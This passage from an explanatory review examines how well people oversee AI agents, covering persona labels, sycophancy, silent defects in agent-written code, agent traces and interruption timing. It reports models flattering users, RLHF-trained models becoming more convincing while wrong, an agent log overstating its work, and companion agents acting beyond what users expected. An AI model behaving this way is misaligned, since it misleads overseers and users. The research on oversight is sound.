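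### Why published accounts disagree

Wiles and colleagues marked their March 13, 2026 draft "preliminary." Its abstract reports a 16% fall in "error catching," but that figure is the fall in the accuracy score, which dropped by 0.069 from 0.44. The share of errors caught fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or 19%. According to Dunham, a version published on July 1 still gave 16%. According to Heil, a later version from November 28 reports 17% fewer errors detected, with the other subgroup results unchanged.

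A fourth figure, 18%, reached the widest audience. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes a Harvard Business Review article by three of the researchers and a colleague, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. It attributes this to a study of more than 1,200 managers and mentions no subgroup. But it also reports that responsibility fell by 9 points for the individual and rose by 8 for the AI, and those are the subgroup's numbers, so the 18% almost certainly describes the same few dozen managers in each arm. It can't be derived from either measure in the March draft, so it probably reflects a revised estimate. The gap between 16% and 19% is trivial compared with the uncertainty in all of these figures.

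Leaving out the subgroup makes a result about roughly a quarter of the managers look like a result about all of them. Rogelberg wrote that people who received the AI employee's document "were able to identify fewer errors," under a headline that called human workers "sloppier and lazier." State of Brand treated the matter as proved in *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026). Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reported that the overall differences were not significant and attributed the 16% to the correct subgroup.

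Rogelberg also reported that participants in the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their companies would use AI. In the March draft, however, the label had no detectable effect on worry about job security. The link with worry and distrust came from the survey, where managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate tended to report more of both. That correlation can't show how the label affects a reviewer.

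The practical size of the effect is also easier to judge as a count than as a percentage. With 20 planted errors, a typical manager in the subgroup would catch between seven and eight from the tool and about six from ALEX-3. If a company dropped the job title, the manager might catch one or two more of the 20 errors but would still miss more than 12.

### Reported trust and errors caught

Much of the research on human-like cues measures how much people trust a system or how accurate they think it is. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot that answered either in text alone or in text with a spoken voice, and called itself either "I" or "the system." People who heard the voice rated the chatbot as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Using "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered people's sense of risk,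 but in only one of the contexts tested.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like terms and some in plain technical ones. Overall, people did not trust the products more when the descriptions were human-like, and the kind of product affected trust more than the language did. Reading about a product is a weaker experience than hearing it speak, which may explain some of the difference.

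These are ratings, and a person may rate a spoken answer as more accurate but still look it up. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring behavior by letting 410 people revise their own decisions after seeing a model's advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model followed its advice more, while those who attributed more feeling and experience to it followed the advice slightly less, if anything.

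That result is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that people automatically defer more to a more human-like agent. If it holds for agents, a persona that suggests competence ("Nora, senior payables specialist") would worry an auditor more than one that suggests warmth.

In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, what managers said about their reviewing did not match how they behaved. At firms that list AI agents, 66% said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. Yet managers at those firms caught fewer errors in the experiment, even when the author was only a tool. Across the whole sample, managers who had read about ALEX-3 reported slightly less influence from knowing the source than those who had read about the tool.

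*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how much of a task people hand over, what they check afterwards and whether they take control back, instead of relying on self-report. Across repeated use, these records captured differences in oversight that trust ratings only partly showed. In an exploratory result, people also delegated more when a graph accompanied the presentation, so a display with no name or voice can also increase delegation.

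### People who choose not to look

Managers had instructions to check, but for the people interviewed in *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), checking could feel like an intrusion. The ten participants, all women aged 19 to 37, had built or modified AI companions on general-purpose models, adding memory, tools and timers that wake the agent while its user is away. Nine considered their agent a romantic partner.

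One of them spent considerable effort connecting an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals by itself. Forwarding the messages by hand would have been easier, but she wanted it to have some privacy. "I wouldn't have to see his letters," she said. Feng and colleagues didn't establish whether she later read any of them. Another participant rarely interfered with the diaries and wishes that her agent wrote.

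Knowing how the system worked didn't dispel this attitude. The woman with the email tool had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but she saw the search as the companion's own decision and was moved by it. Much regulation relies on disclosing to users that a system is "only" software, which she already knew.

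Participants' respect for their agents had limits, which tended to appear when something went wrong. The participant who left the diaries alone asked for a deletion after her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. A third woman changed her agent's access to read-only after it modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. A fourth let her agent act freely but kept final approval over spending, such as takeout orders.

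Very little of this applies directly to work. These women sought out a relationship, chose the agent's character themselves and answered to no employer for its mistakes. An accounts clerk has no reason to protect Nora's private life, and the company pays the clerk to check Nora's work. The managers who read about ALEX-3 also seem to have had a motive other than protecting privacy, since they treated the work as someone else's responsibility.

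A weaker form of the same reluctance might still occur in an office. People sometimes avoid rechecking a colleague's work because it signals distrust, and they could extend the same politeness to an agent that says "I went through all 46 carefully." None of these studies tested this, but it would be easy to do by giving two groups the same 46 matches, showing that sentence to only one group, and counting the errors each group catches.

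Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and found a problem that applies to any conversational agent. Some systems use program code to decide whether the agent may send a message. Others only instruct the model not to repeat an offer that the user has refused, and the model may not follow the instruction. The two look identical in the chat window. When Nora answers "Understood, I won't pay that supplier again," the clerk can't tell from the reply whether any rule has changed.

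### "I'm not sure" in the first person

Conversation can also help people catch errors. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") for some participants, impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") for others, and not at all for others.

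The first-person hedge lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people overrelied less on the system's wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant.

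This is the best evidence in favor of an agent that speaks as "I," and it measures the right outcome, whether people avoid the system's mistakes. The evidence that first-person hedging works better than no hedging is stronger than the evidence that it works better than impersonal hedging, because the impersonal version showed the same tendency. The benefit also doesn't require a full persona, since a text box with no name can print "I'm not sure."

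The pronoun might matter because "I'm not sure" means that the system is unsure, so a reader can look for the answer elsewhere. "It's not clear" could mean that medicine has no settled answer, in which case looking further is pointless.

Hedging works only where the agent registers some doubt. Nora could write "I'm not sure about these two" of the unclear invoices, and the clerk would probably check them more carefully. But the duplicate bill for the March chairs is among the other 46, so it would carry no hedge. If the clerk learns to read a hedge as the sign of a problem, they have a reason not to check the unhedged invoices, and the error gets through more easily than it would with an agent that never hedged. A designer whose agent expresses uncertainty in the first person therefore has to measure how often the unhedged items are wrong, and tell users.

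### Agreeable and fluent replies

People can easily check a conversational agent's work by asking it questions, but *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear, makes that check unreliable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants often gave up correct answers when a user merely questioned them, and they adjusted their feedback on a text to fit the user's stated opinion of it.

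Suppose the clerk asks, "The chairs are fine, right?" A sycophantic agent will tend to say yes. If the clerk asks, "Are you sure about the chairs?", the same agent may apologize and withdraw the match, just as readily when the match was correct. In both cases the answer depends more on the wording of the question than on the dates on the invoice. The assistants in that study are long out of date, and current models will differ in how often they defer to the user, but the clerk still can't use an agent's answer as a check without knowing how often it does this.

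Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models toward answers that people rate highly. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people who check the answers. The models got no better at the tasks, but they became more convincing to people who had a few minutes to judge each answer. The rate at which these people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

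Those results are more direct evidence about oversight than the trust ratings, because people were looking for errors and missed more of them. The training changed only the answers, making them more convincing without adding a name, face or job title. A company could therefore remove Nora's persona and still have this problem if the accounting program displays a fluent paragraph explaining why each invoice matches.

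A warm style may cause errors as well as make them harder to notice. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and then tested them on tasks such as giving medical advice and assessing factual claims. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. This raises *E* in the formula for uncorrected errors, so a person who notices and fixes the same share of errors as before is left with more of them.

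This is a reason not to accept the agent's own account as the check on its work. The clerk can compare the dates on the invoice and the purchase order without asking Nora. It is not a reason to avoid typing requests in ordinary language, which is what Weil and Turley defended.

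## Do people notice errors in work an agent did out of sight?

People often miss errors in work an agent did out of sight. In the closest experiment so far, programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects in code that an agent had written, and they were usually confident about the code where they missed defects. The accounts clerk could catch the duplicate bill for the March chairs by comparing two dates, but nothing prompts the clerk to do so. Research on automation that long predates language models explains why someone who only supervises the work is less likely to think of making that comparison.

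### Why supervising is harder than doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem among operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that this can be close to impossible, even though it looks easier than running the plant by hand.

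Running a process by hand keeps a person's knowledge of it fresh. Manual operators have a mental picture of the plant, built from predictions and decisions they have already made, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form it. An operator who has only been watching has much less information to act on. Longer-term knowledge also fades, because people best remember what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that operators then were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would lack. Similarly, a clerk hired after the invoice agent was introduced may never have matched an invoice.

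People pay less attention when a system runs reliably for a long time. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

A failure in an automatic system is likely to be unusual and to require more skill to handle than ordinary operation. It may also be hard to see, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously." An agent that labels a duplicate invoice "matched" makes its error hard to notice.

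Not all of this applies to office work, because a plant operator may have seconds to respond while the clerk has until Friday. The parts about knowledge and attention apply better, and later experiments support them. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working through the problem to passively taking in information.

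Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how steady reliability affects people's monitoring of an automated system. In a flight simulation, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected most malfunctions. The participants had to catch the ones it missed. For half of them, the computer's correction rate stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some people and 9 of every 16 for others. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the changing system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed. People with the steady system caught far fewer, with no detectable difference between those whose computer missed two malfunctions every ten minutes and those whose computer missed seven.

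Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* that people detected automation failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Competing work therefore seems to be part of the reason people miss failures. This matters for agents because people usually delegate a task so they can do something else.

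### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people notice an agent's errors. Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debate, is one of the researchers. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

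The researchers then had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, so it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

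One task resembles the clerk's job. The program had to calculate a total from a member's charges and refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Two participants lacked usable results for their last task, one of which had a silent defect, so there were 71 attempts at silent defects. Participants resolved 28 (39%). The researchers traced how far each of the other 43 attempts got:

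| Where the attempt fell short | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| **Ran only the required check** | 6 |
| **Checked in a general way**, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| **Tested a specific risk**, but the wrong one | 5 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect** without recognizing it | 5 |
| **Recognized the defect** but didn't fix it | 4 |

In nearly all of these attempts, people did some extra checking. A company that counted clicks or test runs would have concluded that its programmers were overseeing the agent. One participant said that when the example and the required check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

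The results also fit the formula for uncorrected errors. Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (*n* = 0.45) and fixed 28 of those 32 (*c* = 0.88). With perfect correction tools, they would have fixed only four more.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.1 on the hardest task, where the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes and only one of 12 people resolved the defect, and 4.5 on the refund task, where nine of 12 succeeded.

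A better signal was whether people thought they had checked more thoroughly than they usually did. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of five, on the one they resolved. People also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking.

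Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's concern because it suggests people learn to check work by doing that kind of work rather than delegating it. A company that replaces its experienced clerks with people who are good at using agents may lose some of its ability to catch errors.

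#### The effect of a visible failure

Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Another reason for caution is that participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, about the same share as those that came after it. The 39% isn't a clean baseline, because the second round used the same order as the first, and by then everyone had seen a visible failure. Still, if a failure raised people's alertness only temporarily, their performance should have fallen back to near its usual level, not to 9%. The gap between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for task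 difficulty, but chance probably explains some of it.

Telling people about errors they had missed may be more useful. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they had evidence of one. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after learning that one had failed. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone saw their results, leaving no comparison group.

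Real work differs from this experiment in ways that could change the result in either direction. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and they might check more carefully if a mistake could cost their employer money. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, and few companies would keep an agent that was wrong so often. People who see one error in several hundred results have much less reason to be suspicious.

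### Reading an agent's trace

Many agents show a *trace*, a record of their plans, steps, reasons and screenshots, so that people can check work they didn't watch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser.

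In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, including putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. This participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Because the log was the agent's own account of its work, the participant would have had to look in the cart to find the mistake.

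Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Eight of the 12 people in the study said they would want to leave the agent running while they did something else, but most found the trace long and repetitive to come back to.

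The second study tried three shorter summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" version linked each statement to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The flowchart may also have done badly because a sensible series of steps can still contain an error, such as a wrong price. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

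For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red X, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
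|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 73% | 77% |
| **Average time when people caught an error** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer** (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. Their detailed figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Participants also wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which accounts for the entire four-point difference in accuracy. The redesign therefore changed how quickly people found errors and how sure they felt, but not how many errors they found. With only 12 participants, the time saving could also be due to chance.

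The check marks may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. A column of rows marked "matched" in an accounting program has the same weakness. It looks like the result of an inspection, but it repeats the agent's conclusion in a more readable form.

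#### Chat panels and background work

None of these experiments compared an agent with a persona to one without, so they can't show whether Nora's name would change how many errors the clerk catches. They also don't show that background designs are worse than conversational ones. The coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* had a chat panel, and participants sat in front of it while it worked. Magentic-UI also had a chat panel, though the researchers removed it from both displays in their third study.

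The experiments show that people find it difficult to check work they didn't do themselves, even when they can talk to the agent. Some programmers used the chat to ask the agent to "check" its code or handle unusual cases, which left part of the checking to the system that had made the mistake. Checking is probably harder when the agent works in the background, since people see less of the work and return to it later, but these experiments don't measure how much harder.

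### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The programmers and the Microsoft employees spent a short time with these agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) consider what happens over months or years, and summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer."

Mitchell and colleagues start from Bainbridge's work on industrial plants. An agent takes over the tasks that used to exercise a person's judgment, and instead sends the person plans, steps and approval requests faster than anyone can study them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they lose practice, they become less able to tell when a shortcut is unsafe. Mitchell and colleagues add a step that didn't apply to industrial plants. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains its next agent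 on them, that agent may become better at getting approval from tired people.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI assistance, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and first-person accounts by users. None of this evidence measures how many errors people catch when they supervise agents over a long period. The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues gives the training step some support, because training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the full loop only as a possibility.

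The programmers improved between rounds of a single session, after seeing how their solutions had done. This is a reason to doubt that supervising agents always makes people worse at supervising. People who supervise an agent at work seldom get that kind of feedback, because a silent defect they miss may never be discovered. The clerk could approve duplicate payments for years and remember making no mistakes. The decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe may therefore come less from supervising itself than from supervising without ever learning what one missed.

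This also bears on an objection they discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. The difference in feedback seems at least as important, because someone who opens a bad search result usually finds out within seconds.

### Planted errors, rotation and friction

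Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and no one has yet tested them all together on people who supervise agents.

One remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. The main precedent is airport security, where software adds images of dangerous items to X-rays of passengers' bags. Researchers have studied whether the results reliably measure each screener's performance. That supports using planted errors to test oversight, but not necessarily to improve it. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. In the flight simulation, people whose computer steadily missed seven malfunctions were no more alert than people whose computer missed two.

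Planted errors would probably be useful because of the feedback they give. Suppose the accounting program inserts one false duplicate among each week's invoices. If the clerk misses it, the program removes it before Friday's payment and shows the clerk which dates revealed it. The clerk learns of a mistake that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the company loses no money. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of these checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use them to judge performance. A clerk who expects to be judged this way may also get good at spotting planted duplicates while missing other kinds of error.

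Rotation means people regularly do the task themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). During a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions, they gave an automated monitoring task back to some participants for ten minutes, then automated it again. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists this experiment among several in which shifting work between person and machine improved performance or awareness, or preserved skills.

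This is the best-supported of the three remedies, although the evidence comes from simulated control tasks, not office work. It also fits the finding that programming skill helped people catch silent defects. For the clerk, it could mean matching the first ten invoices by hand every Monday. That would take perhaps an hour a week and keep the clerk familiar with what suppliers normally send.

A program can make people think before they accept an agent's work, for example by asking for the reviewer's own answer before it shows the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI advice, though people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The experiment concerned individual decisions, whereas an agent may make hundreds before anyone checks them.

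A company could limit the burden by adding friction to only a few items. Each day the accounting program might pick five of the "matched" invoices at random, hide the agent's match and have the clerk find the right purchase order. If it picked the second bill for the chairs, the clerk would have to look for an order that fit a delivery in March and would find that the company had already paid for it.

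## When should a background agent interrupt?

A background agent should interrupt when going ahead alone risks more harm than asking a question would cause, and it should usually hold the question until the person reaches a pause. Every question takes the person's attention from something else, including checking the agent's other work. Researchers have measured several harms of interruption, and under a rule from 1999, an agent weighs them against the risk of a mistake. The rule is sound, but it gives little protection against silent defects because an agent can only weigh the risks it recognizes.

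### What an interruption costs

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people the same work and varied only when the interruptions arrived. The main tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers in one's head, counting words in a table and filling in a registration form, took about 30 seconds each. The interrupting tasks, choosing a headline for a news item or deciding whether to trade a stock, took about 20 seconds. For half the people, an interruption appeared about halfway through a main task and covered it, while for the other half it appeared between main tasks.

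People interrupted midway made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with about one for the other group. They also rated the interruptions as more annoying (11.4 compared with 7.3 on a 25-point scale), and their anxiety rose more during the session (about 12 points compared with 6, on a scale from 20 to 80).

The extra errors also appeared in uninterrupted tasks, where people in the midway group made about as many errors as in interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might interrupt at any moment could make a person's work worse even when it doesn't.

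The effect on speed is less clear. People in the midway group took between 3% and 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, not counting the interruption itself. But the two groups' times on the main tasks didn't differ detectably, perhaps because people vary so much in speed.

The usual explanation for why interruptions are less disruptive at pauses is that people commit mental resources to a task and release them when they finish. The slowdowns fit this fairly well, since they were largest for counting (27%) and adding (24%), where people keep the running total only in their heads, and smallest for the registration form (3%), where finished answers stay on the screen. A clerk comparing two dates is in a similar position to someone adding a column of numbers. Nora's single message the next morning probably arrives at a better moment, before the clerk has started anything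 else.

People can also respond to interruptions by hurrying. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager answering a backlog of email, with 12 messages in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question. After subtracting the time spent on those questions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. Interruptions did not lead to more errors, but replies were slightly shorter.

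Participants worked faster when interrupted, but they also reported more stress, frustration and effort. On a 20-point scale, they rated their stress at about 9.3 in the interrupted rounds and 6.9 in the quiet one. Their speed showed no detectable difference between questions about human resources, the subject of their task, and questions about how many hot dogs to order for the company party. An agent's question may therefore burden a person even when it concerns their current work.

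The two experiments seem to disagree about errors because they counted different things. Bailey and Konstan counted wrong answers, such as an incorrect sum, while Mark and colleagues counted mainly typing and spelling mistakes. Someone in a hurry can spell every word correctly and still quote the wrong figure. A silent defect is more like a wrong answer than a spelling mistake, so Bailey and Konstan's result is more worrying for oversight. Neither experiment asked people to check someone else's work.

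In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged activity on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. The employees switched to their email within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and to their messages within 15 seconds of 71% of message alerts. After switching to email, they spent an average of nine and a half minutes there and in other programs before returning to anything they had left open.

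People took even longer to settle back into the original task. Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in its window. People who responded to an email alert immediately took a further 16.5 minutes on average to resume their task, and those who responded immediately to an instant message took 11 minutes. The standard deviation for email was 27 minutes, so some very long absences must have raised the average.

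These figures show how long people take to get back to a task once they leave it, whatever made them leave. They don't isolate the effect of an alert, because people who switched to email long after the alert, apparently when it suited them, needed almost as long to resume (15 minutes and 50 seconds).

It also suggests how an agent can make it easier for people to return to their work. People went back sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to those covered by other windows, so an agent's question should leave the person's work visible. People also tried to reach a stopping point before switching. Those who switched within 15 seconds of an alert finished paragraphs at more than ten times their usual rate before they left, and those who put off an email alert finished them at about one and a half times the usual rate. An agent that lets its question wait gives people time to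 reach a stopping point.

None of these interruptions came from an AI agent. An agent's question could be more disruptive than a colleague's message, because the person may first have to work out what the agent has been doing.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking and waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz proposed mixed initiative as a way to resolve the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Under *mixed initiative*, either the person or the system may start an action, and control passes between them. Horvitz based the system's decision about when to act on expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

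Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a certain action, given what the system has observed. For each option, the expected utility is

*p* × (utility if the user wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if the user doesn't).

The system chooses the option with the highest score. In the example below, doing nothing always scores 0, a wanted action scores 1, and an unwanted action scores −3.

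| Option | Action wanted | Action unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1 | −3 | 4*p* − 3 |
| **Ask** | 0.8 | −0.2 | *p* − 0.2 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking before taking an action the user wants is slightly less useful than just taking it, because the question takes time. If the user doesn't want the action, the only harm in asking is the interruption.

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* − 0.2 > 0, or *p* > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 4*p* − 3 > *p* − 0.2, which means *p* is above about 0.93. The system should therefore do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.93, and act above 0.93. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 0.75, so the option of asking also prevents some risky actions when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.93.

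Now suppose an unwanted action does ten times as much harm, −30 instead of −3. The expected utility of acting becomes 31*p* − 30, and acting is better than asking only when 30*p* > 29.8, that is, when *p* is above about 0.993. The lower threshold stays at 0.2, because asking and waiting are no more harmful than before.

Suppose the invoice agent puts *p* at 0.97 for each of its 46 matches, and "acting" means preparing a payment without asking the clerk. If the harm is set at −3, the agent prepares all 46 payments, but at −30 it asks about every one. Somebody at the company has to choose the harm value, which determines how much the clerk sees. Horvitz let users set the utilities themselves, or set the two thresholds directly.

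The rule depends heavily on *p*, so silent defects get through when the agent overestimates it. If the agent never compares the dates on the second bill for the March chairs, it might put *p* at 0.999 because the supplier, item and amount all agree, and prepare the payment even with the harm at −30. A stricter threshold can't make up for this missing check. Raising the harm to −300 would push the upper threshold above 0.999 and make the agent ask about the chairs, but it would also ask about nearly everything else, and the question about the chairs would look like all the others.

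The values of acting and asking also depend on what the person is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse for someone who is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. But a question is worse for that person too. If asking is worth only 0.5 when the action is wanted and −0.5 when it isn't, and a wrong action stays at −3, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.83. An agent that is 85% sure would then prepare a doubtful payment without asking because the clerk is busy, which is a poor reason. Waiting is often better. The clerk doesn't release the batch until Friday, so the agent can hold its question until the clerk finishes the current job.

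The example also assumes that people answer correctly. Suppose the harm is −30 and the clerk mistakenly approves one unwanted payment in ten. Asking about an unwanted payment then has an expected loss of 3.2, made up of 0.2 for the interruption and 3 for the one-in-ten chance of losing 30. The upper threshold hardly changes, but the lower one rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Between those values, the agent should leave the payment unprepared rather than ask about it.

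### LookOut

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used the wording of the message to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

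Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking a date. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while, much as Grok Bot does with consent cards for background work.

LookOut also waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading a message. It based the delay on Horvitz's records of how long people spent on a message before they turned to their calendar, a time that rose with the message's length and then leveled off. Unlike Clippy, LookOut could keep learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after a message.

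Users could set LookOut to appear as an animated character that spoke its questions and listened for answers, or to use ordinary windows and dialog boxes. It estimated what the user wanted the same way in both cases. In manual mode, it acted only after the user clicked its icon, though the user could have it put a small red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. A mark like that interrupts hardly anyone, but it is easy to overlook.

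Horvitz reports no controlled test of whether the rule helped people. LookOut's mistakes were also easier to notice than an invoice agent's. A wrong appointment appeared on screen in front of the person who had just read the email, and they could dismiss it by closing the window. With an invoice agent, a wrong match is listed among 45 correct ones, and the clerk may have no reason to open it.

### Codellaborator and visible presence

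Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, tested several ideas about timing on 18 computer science students. Each student wrote three small Python programs, with up to 30 minutes for each, and used a different version of a coding assistant each time:

- The prompt-only version responded to chat messages and to comments in the code.
- CodeGhost also acted unprompted. It could send a message or change the code itself, but gave no sign of where it was working.
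- Codellaborator acted unprompted in the same way, and showed the agent's own cursor moving through the code, with a bubble for its status ("Writing code..."). It also let the student and the agent hold separate conversations, or threads, beside particular lines.

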